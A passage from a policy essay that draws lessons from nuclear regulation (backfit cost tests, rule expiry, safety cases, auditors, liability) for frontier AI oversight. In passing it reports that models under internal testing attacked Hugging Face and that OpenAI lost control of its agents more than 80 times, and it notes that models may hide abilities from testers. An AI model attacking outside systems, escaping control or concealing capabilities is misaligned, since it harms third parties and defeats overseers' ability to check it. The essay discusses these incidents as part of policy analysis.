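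The cost test doesn't apply to any backfit that the NRC imposed before October 21, 1985. By that date utilities had ordered no new reactors for seven years, and most of the cost escalation had already happened. Pielke thinks changes during construction did more to raise costs after Three Mile Island than any other regulatory instrument. A strict test in 1975 might have prevented some of these changes, but the NRC could have classed many of the fire and cooling requirements as necessary for adequate protection. We therefore can't tell from the rule's history how much money an early version would have saved.

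Staff can also add requirements without writing a new rule. The GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended that utilities have to comply with a new demand only if a designated senior official had imposed it based on a documented analysis, and that the NRC regularly check whether its staff followed this procedure. Even with these safeguards, people can disagree about what counts as a new requirement. In 1997 the owner of the closed Maine Yankee plant asked for relief from emergency-planning rules, and NRC staff first wanted an analysis of whether the plant's stored fuel could overheat. The owner called this a backfit, but the staff said it was not, so they didn't have to justify its cost.

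### A backfit test for AI

Suppose a regulator wants every frontier developer to run a new evaluation. It would cost $200 million in total to develop and carry out, and would stay useful for three years. The catastrophe it is meant to prevent would do $1 trillion of damage. The evaluation's value each year is $1 trillion multiplied by the amount it reduces the yearly chance of that catastrophe.

| Reduction in yearly chance | Value per year | Value over three years | Worth $200 million? |
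|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $300 million | Yes |
| 1 in 15,000 | $67 million | $200 million | Breaks even |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $30 million | No |

The evaluation passes the test only if it lowers the risk by more than 1 in 15,000 a year, and nobody can yet measure that. The result also depends on how long the evaluation stays useful. If new models make it obsolete after one year, it fails even with a risk reduction of 1 in 10,000 a year.

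A cost-benefit test with such uncertain inputs mostly favours the side without the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove that benefits exceed costs, it may never be able to add a rule against an unprecedented catastrophe, and developers may never be able to block such a rule if they must prove that its costs exceed its benefits.

The regulator would do better to publish the break-even figure, ask several independent experts whether the true figure is higher, and approve the requirement for a limited time if most think it is. It could then use incidents to improve the estimate, as the Oak Ridge researchers did with reactor malfunctions. Someone would have to judge how close each incident came to a catastrophe, but the experts would at least have a record of real incidents on which to base their judgments.

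The exception for adequate protection would be a bigger problem for AI than for reactors. Frontier AI laws are mainly about catastrophic risk, so a regulator could describe almost any requirement as necessary to prevent a catastrophe. Legislators could limit the exception by defining the minimum level of protection themselves and making any requirement added under the exception expire after a year. The cost test would still have little effect if most new requirements came in through the exception or through informal requests from the regulator's staff.

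### Keeping the rules fixed during a project

The 1985 backfit rule gave little protection to reactors already under construction. Under the NRC's *Plant-Specific Backfit Procedure*, a new staff position counted as a backfit from the date of the construction permit only if that permit was issued after May 1, 1985. For older projects still without an operating licence, it counted only from six months before the NRC formally accepted the application to operate. Utilities could therefore have spent years building before the NRC had to justify a new demand.

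A smaller British case shows that changing the rules can be expensive even when the work stays the same. Contractors had spent four years removing asbestos from a closed reactor at Winfrith in Dorset when a change of regulators led to their approved plan being withdrawn. The site operator had to get a second asbestos licence, although its contractor already had one. After a 12-month delay, which Fingleton says cost about £8.5 million, the crews did the work in the same way as before.

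An AI developer could register a large training run and be held to the rules in force on that date until, say, six months after release. The developer should be exempt only from new requirements that would force it to retrain the model, not from new rules on filters or monitoring.

Developers could abuse this by registering projects early to escape a rule they expect. *What Should Be Done* also says that models may soon change every week, or even continuously, in which case a training run might never officially end. Both problems are reasons to set a fixed time limit, such as 18 months from registration. A rush of registrations just before a new rule takes effect would suggest that the limit is still too long.

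The regulator would also need emergency powers. The NRC can order an immediate change and document its reasons afterwards. A similar power over AI should require a senior official to name the danger, give the developer written reasons within a few days, and renew the order every month or let it lapse. The June order against Anthropic came without such reasons. If officials use emergency orders for ordinary disagreements, or keep renewing them without new evidence, developers will again not know whether they may release what they have built.

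In 2025 President Trump told the NRC to set clearer limits on changes during construction, but Pielke points out that Congress has not written the limits into law. A later administration could remove them while a reactor is half built. A promise of stable AI rules would be similarly weak if it rested only on an executive order.

### Making old rules expire

A cost test slows the addition of new rules but does not remove old ones. In Britain, even informal guidance has accumulated. ONR expects operators to follow "relevant good practice", meaning accepted ways of controlling a risk. Each new plant's safety features can become part of that practice, and developers then treat them as compulsory for the next plant. Fingleton found that standards had risen this way without any clear link to an increase in risk.

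AI rules will probably go out of date much sooner than nuclear rules. *What Should Be Done* says that a safety standard published in June might be irrelevant by September. A two-year expiry date would therefore suit technical requirements, such as which tests a developer must run, while basic duties like reporting incidents could stay permanent. To renew a requirement, the regulator would publish what the requirement had cost and which problems it had revealed. A test that no model had failed in two years might still be useful as a deterrent, but somebody should have to justify keeping it.

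Reviewing requirements before they expire takes a lot of work. A regulator with 60 technical requirements that each last two years must review 30 a year. An office with only a few staff would probably renew them all without much thought, and companies might put off complying with a rule they expected to lapse. Governments could also lose an important safeguard just because they missed a deadline. A short automatic extension, allowed only once, would prevent that.

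The system is failing if the regulator renews every rule unchanged, or if most rules lapse because nobody reviewed them. The NRC's partial withdrawal of its sunset rule within weeks suggests that mass expiry is hard to apply to a large stock of existing rules. Expiry should be easier to apply to AI, where governments can give each requirement an expiry date when they write it.

### Choosing who has to comply

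A safety rule can apply too widely when its trigger is only loosely connected to the danger. Fingleton found operators applying nuclear safety standards to ordinary lifting equipment, high-voltage electricity and chemicals because they were inside a nuclear site's boundary. The UK government now wants to stop applying licence conditions to activities that do not affect nuclear safety.

A computing threshold for AI has a similar weakness. If training methods improve so quickly that reaching a given level of ability takes only a third as much computation each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today could be matched next year with about 7 × 10^25. The new model would fall below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws despite having the same abilities. The same threshold also covers more and more models behind the frontier, as the EU's has, so it can become too narrow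 and too broad at the same time.

| Trigger | Advantage | What it can miss | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | Developers can predict it before they start | Small, efficient models with dangerous abilities | Serious incidents with models below the threshold |
| Dangerous abilities | Follows the risk most closely | Abilities that testers overlook or a model hides | Users discover abilities that tests did not |
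| Company size | Easy to check, and can cover models used only inside the company | Dangerous projects at small firms | Companies move projects into small subsidiaries |

*What Should Be Done* favours regulating the company, partly because some of the risk comes from how developers use their own models before any release. The attack on Hugging Face by models under internal testing is evidence of this risk. But a small firm with a dangerous model would escape a rule based on revenue alone.

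Company size, computation and dangerous abilities work better as triggers when used together. Company size could determine who must have secure test environments and report incidents, since these duties apply to the whole organization. Computation could be a cheap first screen for smaller firms, and only models that then showed dangerous abilities would need expensive safeguards.

*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, argues that regulators should be able to update such definitions faster than legislators can amend a statute. That would help a threshold keep up with the technology, but it would also let an agency bring hundreds of companies under a law by changing one number. A change that widens a law's reach should therefore have to pass the same cost test as a new requirement.

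### Prescribed steps or safety cases

A regulator can prescribe each step or set a goal and let the developer argue, in a safety case, that it has met the goal. Britain has long preferred setting goals for nuclear power, yet Hinkley Point C in Somerset, where EDF is building two French EPR reactors, is one of the world's most expensive plants. Its estimated cost was £18 billion when the project began in 2016, according to BSS's *UK's Hinkley Point nuclear plant costs raised to £35 bn* (2026). By February 2026 the estimate had reached £35 billion in 2015 prices, with the first reactor due in 2030.

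#### What EDF and the regulator say

In January 2024 Stuart Crooks, the managing director of Hinkley Point C, told staff that EDF had made 7,000 changes to satisfy British regulations, adding 35 percent more steel and 25 percent more concrete (World Nuclear News' *EDF announces Hinkley Point C delay and rise in project cost*). He also mentioned shortages of labour and materials. Devanney uses the 7,000 changes as evidence against reformers who want the NRC to be less prescriptive.

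ONR (2024) disputed this account in September, saying that most of the changes came from the lessons of Fukushima, international standards, experience with other EPRs and EDF's own decisions. In its full review the following month, ONR (2024) could not find a detailed list of the 7,000 changes, but believed that about 5,000 came from the basic design phase and 2,000 from the detailed design. Only about 140 of the detailed design changes, or 7 percent, had a significant effect on safety, cost or schedule. During ONR's original assessment of the design, EDF and its partner Areva had proposed 82 changes, not all of them in response to the regulator.

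ONR also estimated that changes it had influenced added less than 5 percent to the concrete and steel in the main construction contract. EDF told ONR that the concrete in that contract had increased by 21 percent since 2010, so those changes would account for at most about a quarter of the increase. Ground conditions, site-specific buildings and EDF's own improvements probably account for much of the rest.

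Neither side is a neutral judge, since EDF had a budget overrun to explain and ONR was reviewing its own decisions. Counting changes and concrete also leaves out much of the cost of redesign. ONR objected that the reactor's control and safety systems all relied on software from related sources, so one hidden fault might disable them together. EDF and Areva added a backup that uses no software. The protection system went from 18 cabinets to 36, which gave off more heat. This change and a separate review of backup cooling led EDF to enlarge the ventilation system and add a floor to each of two buildings. The extra floors needed little concrete, but engineers had to rearrange everything inside the buildings.

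It was still reasonable to require the backup. French and Finnish regulators had found the same weakness, and the Finnish plant already had a similar backup. ONR accepts that the changes took more effort than EDF and Areva had expected, but says EDF never argued, as British law allowed it to, that the cost was out of proportion to the benefit.

British regulation can't explain most of the EPR's troubles. Projects with this design have run up to 14 years late, with substantial overruns, according to *Sizewell C* (2026) by the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Construction Management's *Hinkley Point C hit by delay and cost hike* reports that EDF attributed Hinkley's latest 12-month delay to electromechanical work. Crooks also reported that crews worked 20 to 30 percent better when they repeated a job on the identical second reactor. That supports finishing a design and then not changing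 it, under either style of regulation.

#### Why developers don't argue

A safety case saves money only if developers are willing to defend a cheaper solution. Fingleton found that British operators rarely did, because they feared delay and a bad reputation with the regulator. One rejected modular construction, which might have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would object, but the regulator said nobody had asked. By contrast, the organization that makes Britain's nuclear warheads saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for less demanding earthquake protection on a new building.

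AI developers may be even less inclined to argue. On the earlier assumptions, a three-month delay would cost Anthropic about $850 million in profit, or around $65 million a week, so the company would rather pay for a useless $50 million test than lose a week disputing it. Rules that let developers propose their own methods could therefore become expensive even if no official ordered anything unreasonable.

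A regulator could reduce this problem by saying in advance what kind of evidence it will accept and by deciding disputes within days. It could also prescribe a few basic precautions, such as isolating models during hacking tests, and leave the rest to the safety case. Prescribed steps are easier for small firms to follow and for officials to check, but they go out of date sooner. Developers can adapt safety cases, but Fingleton found that British nuclear ones had grown so long and technical that they were hard to use. If AI safety cases get longer every year and developers never contest a request, those safety cases are probably becoming hard to use too.

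### Rules that are too slow for the technology

Cost tests and fixed rules could be dangerous when AI models gain new abilities within months. If a regulator needs nine months to analyse a new requirement, and another year passes before it applies to projects already registered, developers could release several generations of models without the protection. A slow decision about reactors usually meant that a known design ran a little longer with a known weakness, but the danger from AI may grow while officials analyse the requirement.

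The emergency power partly answers this objection, as does leaving filters and monitoring outside the freeze. A regulator could also impose a cheap, reversible measure first and do the full analysis while it is in force. But all of these depend on officials noticing the danger in time, and a small agency with little access to the models may not.

Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to build expertise and access to information before imposing heavy requirements. They argue that this would cost companies very little and would prepare governments for several possible futures. They write that the change they expect is so large that, for governments, "virtually anything they can do to even marginally improve the odds" would be worth the cost. That is a reasonable argument for hiring more experts, but if it were applied to developers' duties, it would justify every measure with any benefit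 at all and give regulators no rule for when to stop adding them.

People who think a catastrophe is likely may accept that, since a government can repeal an unnecessary rule but can't undo a disaster. Their argument is strongest for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall them. A regulator could apply the newest requirements to these models on the day of release, even if it had promised at the start of training to keep the rules fixed.

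## Who checks AI developers, who pays and who can sue

A cost test or an expiry date achieves little if the people applying it are too few, too slow or too close to the companies they oversee. American nuclear oversight has had all of these problems, and governments could use some of the same remedies for AI.

### One approval or many

Under the old two-step system, the regulator reviewed each American plant separately, even when two were almost identical. In 1989 the NRC introduced *design certification*, in which it approves a reactor design once and writes the approval into its rules. A utility that wants to build the design then applies for a combined licence. That review focuses on the site and the utility, because neither NRC staff nor opponents can easily reopen issues the certification has settled. Before loading fuel, the utility must show that the finished plant passes the inspections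 and tests listed in the licence.

This mostly spared companies the risk of finishing a plant they might not be allowed to run, but approval was still slow and designs still changed. Westinghouse applied to certify the AP1000 in 2002, and the NRC didn't approve the version used at Vogtle until December 2011. Vogtle's builders then needed permission to depart from certified details, and asked for well over a hundred changes to their licence. If engineers haven't finished a design before the regulator certifies it, they need the regulator's approval for ordinary corrections.

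The nearest AI equivalent would be a common set of tests whose results several governments accept. Suppose five governments each require a $20 million test of the same model, or $100 million in total. If they shared one set of results and each spent $1 million on local questions, the total would be $25 million. The time saved could be worth much more. If each review takes a month and they run one after another, the model is released four months later than it would be with a single review. At the earlier estimate of $65 million in lost profit per week, that delay would cost Anthropic about $1.1 billion.

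When countries accept another country's safety approval, a mistake in that approval spreads to them too. Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and most other countries had accepted its approval. If one team of AI testers misses a dangerous ability one time in ten, adding an equally accurate team that works independently would cut the chance that both miss it to one in a hundred, for another $20 million. Governments should therefore probably pay for two teams that use different methods, but not five.

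Governments can share evidence and still make their own decisions. California's SB 53 already lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. Parekh writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants any federal AI law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. If states shared evidence, developers would still have to meet the strictest state's standard, but they wouldn't have to repeat the same test for each state. Shared testing is failing if governments keep demanding new tests without naming a flaw in the old ones, or if they all rely on one team whose work nobody repeats.

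### Who does the checking

The best evidence that an industry can police itself comes from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities founded after Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams, which include engineers on loan from other utilities, grade each plant and report privately to the plant's managers. Trout (2024) explains in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that utilities insured through the industry's own mutual company must belong to the institute. When the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania ignored the institute's warnings in the 1980s, the institute took them to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the two top executives lost their jobs.

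Trout notes that people who have studied the institute consider it very effective. Automatic shutdowns at the average American reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. The institute's share of that improvement is unknown, because during those years the NRC was also issuing more fines and stationing inspectors at plants, and insurers were sending their own engineers. Neither the institute's teams nor the NRC's caught the corrosion at Davis-Besse in time.

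The institute also had advantages that an AI version would lack. One utility's accident could turn the public against all of them, and the NRC was ready to step in. Most utilities had regional monopolies, so they lost little by telling one another about malfunctions. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a report on a failed test might reveal a product before its release. Developers would probably tell one another about security flaws more readily than about training problems.

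The AI industry's joint promises are voluntary so far. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Utilities have a much stronger reason than a public promise to stay in the nuclear institute, because they would lose their mutual insurance if they left.

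Outside auditors could also check AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) argues that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety claims are true, and that AI gets less rigorous independent scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei wants government agencies, or organizations they license, to test models. He also wants independent evaluators inside each company with "employee-like access". Parekh, who worked at Goldman Sachs for two decades, compares these evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors station at large banks.

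An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy on several hundred polluting factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

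The same payment rules could work for AI, although judging whether a model hides its intentions is harder than measuring smoke. California's planned auditor registry would be a natural place to assign auditors. Evaluators who work inside a company should also rotate regularly, since they may come to share its views. The NRC normally limits resident inspectors to seven years at one site, but two years might be long enough at an AI company.

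| Checker | Main advantage | How it could fail | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Can demand access and stop a release | Has too few experts, or fears blame | Queues grow while reviews find little |
| Licensed auditor | Can hire quickly at market salaries | Wants repeat business from the developer | Developers change auditors after a bad report |
| Peer review | Understands the work in detail | Companies protect their secrets or one another | Outsiders find incidents that members never shared |

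Peer review and private audits are useful alongside a government agency, but they are a poor substitute for it. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, for example, even the industry's own institute had to involve the NRC.

### When the regulator also promotes the industry

An agency can come to favour an industry without anyone taking a bribe. The AEC had to both get reactors built and decide whether they were safe, so bad news about safety threatened its programme. In 1965, researchers updating an accident study for the AEC calculated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 45,000 people. The agency withheld the work, which became public only in 1973. Such an accident was extremely unlikely, but hiding the estimate gave people good reason to distrust the AEC's reassurances. By losing public trust, a weak regulator can create pressure for very strict rules later.

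Splitting up the AEC removed the conflict of interest. But the new NRC had no responsibility for supplying electricity, so its officials had even more reason to fear blame for accidents. The NRC could still be lenient with existing plants, as its slow enforcement of the fire rules showed.

The US government both promotes and oversees AI, somewhat as the AEC did with nuclear power. The Commerce Department promotes American technology exports. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, and it imposed the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models. When the White House announced its accord that September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

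Companies can also gain too much influence by writing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks some regulation is necessary but warns against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic warned investors in its stock market filing that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A law requiring the same testing of everyone would remove much of that disadvantage, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a commercial reason to want one.

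The better way to control costs is to divide decisions among separate bodies. Legislators can weigh AI's benefits against its risks and set the standard a model must meet. An independent agency decides only whether a model meets it, and a separate department promotes the industry. Once a model meets the standard, the agency makes no further demands, so it can avoid endless requirements without becoming friendlier to developers. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help outsiders notice favouritism. If officials often leave for jobs at the companies they approved, or if new rules mainly burden newcomers, the separation isn't working.

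### Who pays, and how long a review may take

Under a 1990 law, the NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. In 2025 it charged applicants about $318 per hour of staff time, and developers of advanced reactors less than half that. It also charges more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor.

These fees spare taxpayers and give the NRC money for staff when applications increase. But the applicant pays for every extra question, useful or not. If reviewers spend another 10,000 hours on a design, the developer's bill rises by about $3.2 million and the agency loses nothing. In 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to enforce its new deadlines by capping the hourly fees it may collect. The agency then bears the cost of being late. This is much safer than approving a plant automatically on the deadline, which would reward applicants for answering slowly. But fee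 caps put the most pressure on reviews of the most unusual designs, which take the longest and are the riskiest to rush.

AI oversight has hardly any money compared with nuclear oversight. The NRC spends more than $900 million a year. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory testing before release, puts funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at $15 million. Anthropic earned about that much every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. At $500,000 per specialist, including overheads, $15 million would pay for 30 people and leave nothing for computing.

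Suppose Congress wanted an AI agency with 300 specialists, costing $150 million a year. A levy of 0.14 percent on Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue, which is about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rate, would cover it. A developer with MiniMax's revenue of $71 million would pay about $100,000 at the same levy rate. If five developers split the bill equally instead, each would owe $30 million, over 40 percent of MiniMax's revenue. A levy based on revenue is therefore better for competition than a flat fee, and it wouldn't give the agency a reason to prolong any particular review.

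Even with enough funding, the agency could struggle to hire staff, because developers can pay experienced researchers several times what civil servants earn. It would probably need an exemption from normal government salaries. Otherwise it might have to rely on the companies for expertise, which would give them another way to influence it.

The agency could also save time by working alongside the developer. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Ortutay. If an agency reviewed the plans during a pause like this, its review might add no delay. A review that began after the pause and took another six weeks would cost about $390 million in profit on the earlier assumptions. Working in parallel and sharing test results make oversight cheaper without requiring the agency to accept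 more risk. A deadline becomes harmful when reviewers repeatedly approve models with important questions unanswered, or pause the deadline by calling applications incomplete.

### Liability and insurance

Developers could also pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to take care even where no rule applies. For reactors, Congress set up such a system in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It now works roughly like this:

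1. The owner of each plant buys $500 million of liability insurance from a pool of private insurers.
2. If an accident does more damage, the owners of all American reactors pay up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments.
3. With 95 reactors, the total comes to about $16 billion.
4. Beyond that, the industry owes nothing more, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims.

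Victims of a nuclear accident don't have to prove that the operator was negligent if the NRC classes it as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The commission decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify.

#### Insurers as regulators

Trout proposes something similar for frontier AI. A developer would be liable for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Liability would be *strict*, meaning victims wouldn't have to prove fault, and *exclusive*, meaning only the developer would owe them compensation. It would also be capped, and developers would have to buy insurance.

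Without insurance, a company that risks doing $1 trillion of damage but owns $50 billion of assets has little reason to worry about the $950 billion it couldn't pay. The fastest-moving developers may also be those that most underestimate the danger. An insurer would turn a remote, uncertain loss into a premium that developers have to pay every year.

Trout also expects insurers to act as regulators. Insurers can learn little about rare catastrophes from past claims, so they would need to study how one might happen, inspect developers and advise them on prevention. Ordinary insurers may hesitate to pay for safety research because their competitors would benefit too. Nuclear insurers have less of this problem because they combine their funds in one pool. Trout thinks AI insurers would do the same and might regulate more effectively than today's public agencies, though not well enough to replace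 them.

The nuclear precedent supports this less than it first appears to. Private insurers cover only about 3 percent of the $16 billion, and reactor owners have promised to pay the rest. Anthropic's filings suggest that cover for AI will be harder to find. In one filing, which advocacy groups quote in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the company warns that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Smaller losses can also exceed cover. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

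A pool among developers might be more practical. If five developers guaranteed $16 billion in equal shares, each would owe up to $3.2 billion after an accident. The largest could afford that, but small firms would need a lower share. Each developer would also have a financial reason to watch the others, much as nuclear operators do. However, the pool's members could use its safety standards to keep out competitors. If they refused to cover new firms without giving a specific safety reason, that would be a warning sign.

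#### Whether a cap subsidizes risk

Critics object that a liability cap makes the public pay for part of the risk a company takes. If a reactor accident did $200 billion of damage, the Price-Anderson pool would cover about 8 percent, leaving $184 billion uncovered. The value of this protection to the company depends on the risk of a meltdown, which is disputed. If the yearly risk is 1 in 50,000 per reactor and every meltdown does that much damage, the protection is worth about $3.7 million per reactor per year, or $0.4 million if only one meltdown in ten is that bad. At a risk of 1 in 1,500, the figures are $123 million and $12 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at only about $600,000 per reactor per year, but warned that the number was imprecise.

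Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. A legal cap well above the company's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would therefore make it pay for more of the harm than it does now. This argument is convincing for most firms, but a cap can still discourage worthwhile precautions. Suppose a developer can spend $300 million a year to cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. This would reduce the expected harm to the public by $1 billion a year. With liability capped at $200 billion, the developer avoids only $200 million of expected losses, so it saves money by doing nothing, and safety rules have to require the precaution instead.

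In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested instead that when a developer causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse, courts should add punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. If a break-in did $5 million of damage but the same conduct had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the developer would pay another $100 million. This would penalize near misses while the company can still pay. However, a jury would have to choose a probability that experts can't agree on, and choosing 1 in 1,000 would raise the extra damages to $1 billion.

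All of these schemes depend on knowing what the developer did. Most testing happens inside the company, often before release, and an escaped or stolen model can do damage without going on sale. Some 2025 proposals for catastrophic AI liability would therefore also require developers to document their testing and safety decisions. Without those records, a court may be unable to tell whether a company was careful.

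### Courts

#### Challenging an approval

Under the two-step system, opponents could contest a reactor again just before operation, when each month of delay was most expensive. With a combined licence, they can usually get a hearing at that stage only by showing that the finished plant probably fails one of the agreed tests. Opponents generally have 60 days to challenge a licence in federal court. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that only parties to the NRC's own proceeding may do so.

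Early deadlines for legal challenges protect builders, but they can exclude people who learn of a danger too late. This would be a greater problem for AI, because a model's abilities may become clear only after many people have used it. If Congress creates an approval process for frontier models, outsiders could submit evidence during the review and have 30 days to appeal. The developer could release the model in the meantime unless a judge found that serious harm was likely. Models that anyone can download and nobody can recall should be released only after the appeal process ends. The regulator should accept new evidence of danger at any time. The right to appeal would be of little use if judges dismissed nearly every appeal because outsiders could not see the test results.

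#### California against OpenAI

AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), so disputes about how careful developers should be have begun to reach courts under much older laws.

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that it had published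 detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer has found.

The outcome of Bonta's lawsuit is very hard to predict. Neither of the laws he invoked specifies how secure a test environment must be, whereas the NRC's fire rules required utilities to separate certain cables by 20 feet. The size of the penalty is also unclear. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the more than 80 times OpenAI lost control of its agents counts as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000. If the court instead counted each misled user as a violation, and there were 10 million of them, each defendant would owe $25 billion.

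Florida sued OpenAI in June for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, and is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Four days before California's suit, advocacy groups sued five developers to halt further development, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported. If the groups won, one state judge could do more to stop frontier AI than any American law now does, without applying anything like a backfit test.

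Litigation has advantages over a weak regulator. OpenAI admitted the 80 losses of control to the attorney general's office, which could subpoena the company for answers. The state complains that OpenAI supplied little beyond public information and redacted messages, but the case is still a reason to give an AI agency firm powers to obtain records. The agency could then learn of incidents early and issue one standard for secure testing, instead of leaving several courts to set their own.

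Clear rules would not end lawsuits. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not stop a state jury from awarding punitive damages against a nuclear company. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks that obeying AI rules should not protect developers from liability. A reasonable compromise would make developers pay for actual damage whether or not they followed the rules, but reserve punitive damages for those that broke the rules or concealed what they knew. Developers that complied could then better predict what they would owe, and would still have a reason to fix dangers the regulator had missed.
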